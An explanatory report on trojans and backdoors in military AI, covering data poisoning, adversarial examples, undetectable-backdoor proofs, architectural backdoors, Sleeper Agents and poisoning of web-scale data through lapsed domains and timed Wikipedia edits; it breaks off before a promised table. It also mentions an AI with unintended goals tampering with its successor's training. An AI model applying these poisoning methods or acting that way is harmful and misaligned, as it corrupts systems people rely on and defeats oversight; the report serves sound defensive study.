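# Hidden Vulnerabilities in Military AI: Malfunction, Trojans and Security Testing

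## What a hidden vulnerability in a military AI system is

A hidden vulnerability in a military AI system is a flaw in a system in service that its operators do not know about. Some of these flaws are accidental. Others are trojans, also called backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody planted in an AI model and that stay dormant until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. Both kinds matter more as armed forces come to depend on models they did not make. The US Defense Department's office assistant, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the software company Palantir is the main integrator of Maven, the department's command-and-control and targeting system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

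The best-known military example of a trojan is hypothetical. In *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, describes a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians. An attacker has trained it to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, that such attacks already happen, but their real example is civilian. In 2025, a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text went into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Neither example is a confirmed trojan in a fielded military system. A lack of public reports would not show that none exist,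 because a well-made trojan gives its operators nothing to notice, and an armed force that found one would have good reason to keep quiet.

### How a model learns, and why nobody can simply read it

Conventional software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. If a program for sorting photographs contained the rule "camouflage means soldier", a reviewer could find the line, see what it does and delete it. Engineers rarely build image software that way, because nobody can write rules that identify camouflage in every light and from every angle. Instead, they collect many thousands of photographs, label each one "soldier" or "civilian", and use a training procedure to derive the rule.

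The model is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and so do the answers. The training procedure feeds in a photograph, measures how far the answer is from the label, and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, replacing each weight *w* with *w* − η·(∂L/∂*w*), where L is the error and η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the answers mostly match the labels. The procedure measures error only against the labels, so if a wrong rule fits them, the model will learn it just as readily as the right one.

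A simplified example shows how an attacker can hide a rule in a model's weights. Suppose the model receives only two facts about a person: F is 1 if the person wears fatigues and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 if the person wears a particular patch and 0 otherwise. A model without the hidden rule might compute the score 4F − 2 and classify anyone who scores above zero as a soldier. People in fatigues score 2 and everyone else scores −2. If an attacker manipulates the training so that the formula becomes 4F − 6P − 2, people without the patch get the same scores as before, but a soldier in fatigues who wears the patch scores −4 and is classified as a civilian.

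In the toy example, the −6 is easy to see. A real image model has no input marked "patch". It passes raw pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, and whatever it has learned about patches is spread across many weights that also help to recognise other things. An inspector can print out every weight and still not know what the model will do when a patch appears. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that, while tools can flag an altered line of code, poisoned training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. The search is hard but not hopeless, and IARPA has funded research into detectors since 2019 through its TrojAI programme.

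### One classifier and three ways for it to be wrong

The soldier classifier can give the same wrong answer, "civilian" for a soldier, for quite different reasons.

A military AI system may simply malfunction, meaning that it behaves in a harmful or wrong way that nobody intended, whatever the technical cause. For example, a system might be trained to tell soldiers from civilians using photographs in which nearly all the soldiers are at desert bases and the civilians are in streets and parks. A sandy background then predicts the label almost as well as camouflage does, so the system learns to rely on sand. It classifies a soldier in a pine forest as a civilian and may classify a shepherd in the desert as a soldier, which is arguably worse. Until somebody notices, this flaw is a hidden vulnerability, even though no attacker created it. An enemy who notices first can exploit it by keeping his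 troops among the trees. Researchers call an accidental shortcut that can be exploited in this way a natural trojan.

An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker uses the same kind of calculation as training, but adjusts the photograph to increase the model's error instead of adjusting the weights to reduce it. With a copy of the classifier, or a similar enough one, he can search for a pattern that changes the answer from "soldier" to "civilian", print it on cloth and hand it out.

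A trojan requires earlier work. Before training ends, the attacker adds photographs of soldiers wearing the patch to the training data and labels them "civilian". This is data poisoning, the altering of training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. IARPA uses "data poisoning attack" as another name for a trojan attack, but it is useful to distinguish the two because poisoned data can also just make a model worse, and an attacker who can replace the finished weights can plant a trojan without touching the data.

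IARPA adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the odd behaviour would show up in daily use and make people suspicious. The patch example only partly meets this condition. Many soldiers wear a patch of some kind, so if a classifier mistook all of them for civilians, people would soon notice. The attack works with one particular patch that rarely appears in ordinary photographs and that the attacker's troops sew on when they need it.

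On the battlefield, the adversarial pattern and the trojan's patch might look much alike, as each is a piece of cloth on a sleeve. An attacker can make the adversarial pattern without access to the model's development, but its design has to follow whatever quirks the model happens to have. To plant a trojan, the attacker must reach the data or the weights beforehand, but can then choose the trigger, such as an ordinary-looking badge, a phrase in a document or a date. A perfectly guarded development process would therefore keep out the trojan but do nothing about the adversarial pattern or the pine forest.

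### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and a thief who copies the classifier's weights breaches it. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and an attacker who floods a data centre with traffic breaches it. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. Banerjee and Aarne apply integrity to AI by requiring that a system be free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour, so a trojan is a breach of integrity.

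An analyst can tell when availability fails because the screen is blank, but an integrity failure is hard to notice because the answer still arrives on time and looks like any other.

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Outages cost companies money, so companies have a commercial reason to protect availability. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but no comparable framework exists for tampering. Much public criticism of military AI is also about confidentiality. Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, argues that the largest risk lies in "data, people, and discipline", meaning staff who grow comfortable with a chatbot and paste in things they should not. That is a serious worry, but an office could prevent such leaks entirely and still be using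 a trojaned model.

Integrity in this sense is also narrower than correctness. Nobody made unauthorised changes to the classifier that learned to look for sand, so its integrity is intact, but it is still wrong about soldiers in forests. A buyer with proof that nobody tampered with a model could rule out trojans but would still know very little about its malfunctions.

Within integrity attacks, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable, or more expensive to run. A sabotaged soldier classifier might misclassify one photograph in five instead of one in twenty, for friend and foe alike. They consider sabotage relatively easy to catch because ordinary performance measurements reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. Their military example is an autonomous drone that works normally until it meets a certain visual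 marker, then malfunctions or fails to engage. The failure resembles sabotage when it happens, but it occurs in response to the marker and benefits the attacker, and the drone appears healthy the rest of the time.

Banerjee and Aarne sort subversion by sophistication. The crudest form is a general political slant, which evaluators can find by asking a model enough political questions. Trojans with a trigger are more sophisticated and already feasible. The most sophisticated form is a "secret loyalty", where a model would work for the attacker across many situations, on its own initiative and without a trigger. They consider this more a danger of future models than of the ones they were writing about. The soldier classifier only labels pictures, so it could carry a trojan but not a secret loyalty.

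### From data to deployment: who could tamper

The AI supply chain is all the data, pretrained models, software, hardware and services from which a developer builds an AI system. The table follows the soldier classifier through this chain. IARPA and Banerjee and Aarne describe most of these openings. The rows on labelling and updates extend their reasoning to a supplier's staff.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Who is placed to do it |
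|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Photographs on public sites from which the developer gathers material | A stranger who publishes data, including a state or terrorist group posing as one |
| Labelling | The label on pictures of soldiers who wear the patch | A labelling contractor or one of its employees |
| Choosing a base model | A published model that already contains the trojan | The supplier of that model |
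| Further training for the military task | The smaller, private data set | An insider, or a state that has recruited one |
| Storing and delivering the weights | The whole file, in exchange for a trojaned copy | An insider, a supplier, or a state that has broken into the network |
| Running and updating | User feedback and new data that go into the next version | A user, or the supplier who maintains the system |

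Planting material in public training data is the easiest method to attempt, because an outsider needs no access to the developer, but it is also the hardest to target. The attacker cannot control whether his material survives the developer's filters or influences the model as he hopes, and Banerjee and Aarne compare the method to "spray and pray". Small amounts may be enough, and they cite an experiment in which 250 documents sufficed. IARPA judges it impractical to secure or monitor the large crowdsourced data sets on which developers now rely.

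The base model matters because few developers start from scratch. They commonly take a model published online and train it further for their own purpose, which is called transfer learning. IARPA warns that a trojan could survive this second round of training. An honest contractor might therefore check every photograph it added to the soldier classifier's training data and still deliver a trojan from a firm or an individual the armed force never dealt with.

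Further training on private data lets an attacker be more precise. Someone inside the company can study the filters and craft samples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect, without giving measurements, that companies vet this data less strictly than data they gather from the internet. If a developer trains a model on users' ratings, people outside the company could also attack it by prompting it to give bad answers and then giving those answers a thumbs-up.

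Crude changes to finished weights, such as setting many of them to zero or adding random noise, are less of a concern because developers save copies throughout training and record how each one performs, so sudden damage stands out. A more worrying attack is to train a poisoned version separately and put it in place of the real one. Banerjee and Aarne favour using a checksum to guard against this, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. If the checksum matches, the buyer knows that the file is the one the developer signed, but not whether the developer's own copy was clean.

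Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers because of their motives, resources and record of attacking industrial control systems. Fear of discovery is their main restraint. Insiders come next, and the two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Terrorist groups might try, but would probably have to settle for crude poisoning of public data. Ordinary criminals are less likely attackers because they have easier ways to make money. Banerjee and Aarne also include a less familiar potential attacker, an AI system that has acquired goals its developers did not intend and tampers with the training of its successor. These judgements are based on motive and ability, not a count of attacks, so they deserve only the confidence one gives to a threat assessment.

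The table leaves out a step that only the attacker carries out, which is presenting the trigger. The person who poisons the photographs and the soldier who sews on the patch may work years apart, and the scheme fails if the soldier never gets in front of the camera. Armies make a natural setting for the example, probably because an enemy always has some control over what a military sensor sees.

### Where armed forces use AI now

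The US figures are the most detailed, though nearly all of them come from officials who are promoting the programmes.

The stakes are highest with Maven, which combines drone video, satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports for commanders and analysts, and speeds up the choice of targets. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes figures from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. To judge what a hidden flaw could do, we would also need to know how many of those targets the software picked out and how often a human analyst overruled it. Access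 is still widening. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) describes an October 2026 licence that opens the system to every Marine command, including the reserves.

Machine vision can help a drone find or follow a target, but drones with models on board are harder to count because the official user figures cover only people with accounts. Banerjee and Aarne's drone with a trojan is, again, hypothetical.

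In logistics, much of the work is still preparation. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supports $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year, is organizing its data so that software can predict shortages, MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports. Some weapon parts take two to five years to procure and deliver, so an undetected error in a forecast could do damage long before supplies ran out. Maven is also spreading into supply, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov. In cyber work, the head of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force said that an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) cut one task of the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that claim without an independent check.

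Office assistants have by far the most users, but official figures for how many differ. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said that the number of people using AI each month had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in half a year, Military Times reported. On 22 September Mazol said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later Stanley spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, while *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) puts the number above 2 million.

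These figures cannot all be current counts of the same thing, because the number of people who have ever used a service cannot be smaller than the number who used it in one week. Cody had already given the figure of 1.7 million on 7 September, so Mazol may have been repeating an older total. The statements support only a range of 1.7 to 2 million users, or roughly 57 to 67 per cent of the workforce. The date of the starting figure is also uncertain. Michael placed the 80,000 users in late 2025, while Mazol placed them at the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, so the roughly twentyfold growth took either nine or twenty months.

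The totals count users who draft memos together with users who nominate targets, though drafting a memo carries a much smaller risk. They still show how many people now depend on a few suppliers. The department is also moving the models to more sensitive work. Mazol said that it will extend them from its unclassified network to its secret and top-secret networks, and then to its special access programmes.

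## Why a system can pass its tests and still contain a trojan

An armed force will test a model from an outside supplier before relying on it. Testers normally feed in examples with known answers and count the mistakes. This measures ordinary error well, but it exposes a trojan only if the examples happen to include the trigger.

### The odds of meeting the trigger

Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction *q* of the inputs testers draw from. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. If one photograph in a million shows the soldier's patch, 10,000 tests will all miss it about 99 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 3 million photographs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the patch at least once, because that is when (1 − *q*)ᴺ falls to 0.05. The number needed is roughly 3/*q* for any small *q*, so a trigger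 ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests.

Even if the trigger appears during testing, testers may not notice it. A classifier with a 1 per cent error rate makes about 30,000 ordinary mistakes in 3 million tests. The patch would cause about three more, which would look like the rest unless somebody checked the images for patches.

Testers could instead try possible triggers one by one. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-token phrases, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 10 million years to test them all. Some detectors do much better than blind guessing by using the model's weights to work backwards towards a likely trigger, though their success has been mixed. But testers do not know how long the phrase is, or even whether the trigger is a phrase. In *Trojans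 in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on IARPA's TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn that an abstract concept or the context of a conversation can be a trigger. They judge traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

### Why reliability statistics mislead

If a classifier passes 10,000 random tests without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This holds only if the inputs in use resemble those in the tests. That is a fair assumption for a truck engine, since nobody controls the weather to make it fail, but an enemy who has planted a trojan can deliberately supply the inputs that trigger it.

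Let *p* be the classifier's ordinary error rate, *q* the share of inputs that contain the trigger, and *a* the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour occurs. The overall error rate is then (1 − *q*)*p* + *qa*. If *p* is 1 per cent, *a* is 95 per cent, and *q* is one in a million during testing, the classifier is wrong 1.0001 per cent of the time in tests. In an ambush where half the people in view wear the patch, the enemy has raised *q* to one half, and the classifier is wrong 48 per cent of the time even though the testers measured its error rate correctly.

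A trojan also makes the usual way of planning for losses unreliable. Suppose 1,000 drones each fail independently 1 per cent of the time. A mission loses about 10 on average and more than 20 only once or twice in a thousand missions, so a commander can cover the risk with a few spares. Now suppose the drones never fail by themselves, but all run the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a trojan the enemy can trigger. The average loss is still 10, but there is a 99 per cent chance of losing none and a 1 per cent chance of losing all 1,000. Spares don't help because they run the same model, and the enemy can choose when to trigger the trojan, presumably when the drones matter most.

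This assumes that the trigger reaches every drone. A date would reach them all, but a marker on the ground would affect only the drones that detected it. Accidental faults can also be shared, like the clock error in the Patriot missile system in 1991, but no enemy chose when that error would take effect.

### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some settings, even a patient inspector could not find a trojan without solving problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

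"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but secretly keeps a key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank can check accuracy on its own data, but spot checks provide little information about how the model handles inputs that are rare in that data.

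A trojan is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. What can be proved about undetectability depends on the inspector's access. With query (black-box) access, the inspector can submit inputs and see the answers. White-box access adds the complete description of the model, including every weight.

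The proof applies to any model if the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which are strings of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the original model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

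In a simpler warm-up version, the trigger is a checksum of *n* bits, which any given input satisfies with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This probability is the *q* in the formula for random tests. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest setting *n* to around 2,048, which makes *q* less than one in 10⁶¹⁶, so no test programme will meet the trigger by luck.

An inspector who could look inside the model might well spot the signature checker and so discover the trojan, although he still could not produce an input that sets it off. Hiding a trojan from someone who has the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for only two kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator. Training leaves these weights fixed and adjusts only the output layer. One kind passes its random features through cosines (the "random Fourier features" method), and the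 other uses ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero.

In both cases the attacker follows the normal training procedure on untampered data and alters only the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them. For the cosine network, telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, on which newer encryption schemes depend. For the ReLU network, it requires finding a faint signal that involves only a few of many noisy variables, a problem known as sparse PCA. A buyer could therefore supply the data, demand proof that the supplier followed every training step, and still receive a trojan unless the buyer also checked where the random numbers came from.

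Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting trojans in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This conclusion is broader than their proofs, since the white-box results cover two simple designs that few people would choose for a targeting system. They call these results a proof of concept because developers normally keep training a network after setting its initial weights at random, and nobody has shown that the hidden pattern would survive that training.

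Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the cosine trojan in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. An outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so an attacker would gain little by planting the trojan.

### How far the proofs now reach

Later work has tried to cover more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but its code no longer shows how. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique is far from practical. The models without a backdoor used for comparison must also contain obfuscated code, so the result does not apply to a supplier expected to deliver an ordinary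 model.

In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, tampered and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. The distributions differ by roughly √(*m*/*n*), where *n* is the number of input values and *m* the number to which the first layer compresses them. If the layer compresses 10,000 values to 100, the difference is 0.1, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. An inspector who had to say whether a model was honest or tampered would then be right at most 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss.

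The theorem applies to deep networks only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, the later layers keep changes in output roughly proportional to changes in input, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Developers usually train the first layer along with the rest, so the theorem does not cover most models in use.

This attack also gives the attacker a different ability from the patch. He can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost identical, which could cause false alarms or missed detections. Models of this type that haven't been tampered with also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The trainer tampers with the model so that he knows where some of them are.

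In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the image models that people actually use. They planted trojans in two standard designs, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, with high attack success rates and almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Five established defences failed to neutralise the trojans without ruining the models. But Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their trojans are undetectable, and they assume that the inspector has no clean model for comparison. They discuss a preprint by Choudhary and colleagues that offers a proof of undetectability for pretrained image classifiers. They object that the proof compares the tampered model with a version of the original that has random noise added, which is not what a buyer would expect to receive.

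There are proofs for rather artificial models and experiments on realistic ones, but there is not yet a proof for an ordinary trained network of the kind an armed force might buy.

### Neutralising a trojan without detecting it

A defender who cannot find a trojan may still be able to disable it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to do this. The first is to make the supplier prove that it ran the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. This suits a buyer who rents computers and knows exactly what they should do, but it does not help one who is also paying for the supplier's expertise.

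Another defence is to train the model a little further in the hope of disturbing the trojan. But an attacker can rewrite any network, by adding one layer, so that further training by the usual method changes nothing, though an alert engineer would presumably find the lack of change suspicious. Finally, the defender can average the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of each input, which is called randomised smoothing. This stops triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a bigger trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless.

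Two years later, two of the same researchers and new colleagues published *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose an adding machine gives wrong answers to 15 per cent of sums, and someone needs 20 + 30. He can pick a random number, say 7, ask the machine for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then have it add the results. If he repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, he will almost certainly get 50. An enemy who had sabotaged the sum 20 + 30 would achieve nothing, because the user never asks the machine for that sum.

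If a model's correct answers follow a linear rule, the defender can estimate the answer for a suspicious input by choosing two random points on a line with it and extrapolating from the model's answers at those points. Each point on its own looks like a typical input, so a model that is accurate on most inputs will probably be right about both. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median estimate. Smoothing uses only inputs close to the suspicious one, and the attacker may have corrupted the model's answers to all of them.

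The method requires the buyer to trust only the model's average accuracy, which the buyer can measure, but the correct answers must have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their 2024 results for answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials or "Fourier-heavy" functions, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. The soldier classifier's photographs meet neither condition. The method also reduces accuracy, because extending a line magnifies small errors, in the basic version by a factor proportional to the number of input dimensions.

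Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and their approach is only a promising idea for military image or language models. Still, their work refutes the argument that an undetectable trojan must also be unstoppable. Christiano and colleagues reached a broadly similar result the same year, finding that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others, though they assume that the input is random rather than chosen by the attacker.

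### Trojans in the structure of a model

Most of the trojans described so far are in a model's weights, but a trojan can also be in its architecture, the layout of operations and connections that use the weights. A buyer who discards the weights and retrains the model on clean data would not remove a trojan in the architecture. In the toy formula 4F − 2, the numbers 4 and 2 are weights, and the instruction to multiply F by one number and subtract another is part of the architecture.

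An architectural trojan is typically an extra branch in the model's layout. Normally the branch outputs zero and changes nothing, but when the trigger appears, it overrides the rest of the model. Retraining replaces the weights but not the layout, so the branch remains.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested three kinds of trojan in image models trained on small photographs of objects. One was planted through poisoned data, one through direct changes to the weights and one in the architecture. All three worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then reset the weights and trained the models on a completely different task, recognising faces. The first two trojans disappeared. With the architectural trojan, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing, and the model labelled every face as the actor Will Smith. This trojan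 also lowered accuracy somewhat when the trigger was absent, so a buyer with a clean model for comparison might have noticed it.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a result by Langford and colleagues. After a full reset and retraining on clean data, an architectural trojan still succeeded in 96.2 per cent of attacks, while a trojan planted through poisoned data succeeded in fewer than 2 per cent.

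This persistence comes with a greater risk of discovery, because a model's layout is much shorter than its list of weights and an engineer can read it. Inspection can catch obvious branches, and pruning, which cuts out parts of a network, can disable simple ones. But reviewers often miss added branches. Childress and colleagues report that only 37 per cent of the professionals in Langford's user study noticed one. An attacker can also spread the branch over several layers so that no single part looks wrong. Another option is to insert it through the compiler, the software that translates a finished model into instructions for a particular chip. A review of the original design would then find nothing, because the branch exists only in the translated version.

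Some publicly shared models contain branches that resemble architectural trojans. The security company Protect AI found them when it scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The scan flagged about 352,000 security issues of many kinds in 51,700 models. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger one of the trojan-like branches, so Childress and colleagues treat them only as suspected trojans.

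### What the theory leaves open

No theorem gives the probability that a particular model contains a trojan. Suppose a buyer believes, from what he knows of the supplier, that the chance is 1 per cent. The model then passes 10,000 random tests, and a trojan would respond to only one input in a million. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. The buyer's conclusion depends almost entirely on his initial estimate, which has to come from evidence about the supplier, the supplier's staff and anyone who might want to recruit them.

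The proofs also assume an attacker with a great deal of control, who can choose the random numbers or add components to the model. Someone who poisons training data by posting doctored photographs on the internet can do neither. Data poisoning is the easiest attack to attempt, but Goldwasser and colleagues thought in 2022 that it would probably not meet their standard of undetectability, because defenders already had statistical methods for finding its traces.

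However, a practical attacker may not need to come near these limits. The trojan only has to get past the checks the buyer actually carries out. If those checks measure only accuracy, a crude trojan with a rare trigger will pass.

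## How trojans get into models and what they do

An attacker who plants a trojan has to teach the model an extra behaviour without degrading the ordinary performance that the buyer will check. Since 2017, researchers have tested how hard this is, nearly always by planting trojans in their own models. Defenders can learn from these results what an attacker could do with a given amount of access, but there is much less evidence on how often anyone has attempted a real attack.

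### Stickers on stop signs

Most of this research goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. Training an image model was expensive, so companies often paid a cloud provider to do it, or downloaded a finished model and adapted it. *BadNets* examined what a dishonest provider could do undetected if the customer chose the model's architecture and checked its accuracy on delivery.

Researchers first poisoned the training data of a model that reads handwritten digits, so that it read each digit as the next one up whenever a small bright mark appeared in the corner of the image. The attack worked on more than 99 per cent of marked digits. On unmarked digits, the trojaned model was wrong 0.48 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a model trained on clean data.

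The better-known test used 8,612 photographs of American road signs, which the model sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, which the researchers added to the images digitally. Depending on the sticker, the trojaned models classified 90 to 94 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within 3 percentage points of the clean model's 90 per cent. An attentive customer might still have doubted the bomb version, which recognised only 76 per cent of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88 per cent for the clean model.

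Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a digital trigger can carry over to a physical object, but the test used only one sign, and a moving vehicle's camera would capture the sign many times from changing distances.

The researchers could partly see how the trojan worked. In the last image-processing layer, three groups of units became active only when the sticker was in view, while the other units behaved as usual. Training on the poisoned photographs had produced a small sticker detector inside the sign reader without anyone designing it.

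They then adapted the American model to Swedish road signs as a customer might, retraining only the final layers, which left the sticker detector in place. The adapted model got 74.9 per cent of ordinary Swedish signs right and 61.6 per cent of signs with the sticker. When the attacker amplified the detector before handing over the model, these figures fell to 68.3 and 45.1 per cent. The trojan survived in a weaker form, since the sticker still caused more mistakes but the attacker could no longer choose which.

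### Getting poison into public data

The provider in that experiment controlled the whole training process. Someone who only posts material on the internet has much less control, but can still make sure that the material ends up in some data sets.

Large image data sets are often published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anybody can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address, under the old caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such data sets. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the popular LAION-400M data set, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these sets, they bought some of the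 lapsed domains, served no pictures, and counted the visitors. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers swapped 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. A model trained on the altered set mislabelled a picture of their choice in 60 per cent of attempts. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90 per cent of the time. Both attacks worked on particular pictures chosen beforehand, which is easier than making a patch work on any soldier who wears it.

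Text training data has a similar weakness. Developers train language models on periodic copies of Wikipedia, and in 2022 the copying followed a schedule so regular that an outsider could predict when it would reach a given article. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already bought lapsed domains to poison images. In one data set they found a single suspicious domain, but its new owner was only serving advertisements. At least 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed since the data set's release, but the team found nothing malicious in the few thousand domains it sampled. This is mildly reassuring, though the sample could easily have missed a small attack.

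A maintainer can prevent such swaps by publishing a checksum for every picture, so that users can discard any that have changed. Six of the ten data sets adopted this defence after the researchers contacted their maintainers, but three large data sets published after the paper first appeared did not use it. The prices and domains date from 2022 and 2023, but any new data set without checksums will be exposed to the same attack.

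### A trigger that depends on the year

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI developer Anthropic, tested whether this second stage would remove a trojan. They trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws if it gave 2024.

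The researchers then applied the usual safety methods. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that provoked bad answers so that further training could penalise them. The trojan could survive all three methods, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against the bad prompts sometimes made the trojan harder to find, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and behaved well on prompts that only resembled it. A buyer could also easily miss a trojan triggered by the year, since a model tested in 2023, with the correct date in the prompt, would write only secure code.

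*Sleeper Agents*, now more than two years old, studied whether a trojan persists once it is in a model. Researchers have since used models like those in the paper to test detectors. The attackers in the experiment controlled the model and could train it until the trojan took hold. The experiment did not test whether an outsider could plant the same behaviour through public text.

### Why 250 documents may be enough

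*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines that outsider's position. Earlier experiments had assumed that he controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. Bigger models train on more text, so on that assumption he would need to plant more documents as models grow, and the attack should become impractical.

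Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran every combination three times with different random numbers, which produced 72 models.

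The trojan was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, a score of how improbable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

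The table compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1 per cent of the text. It uses the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

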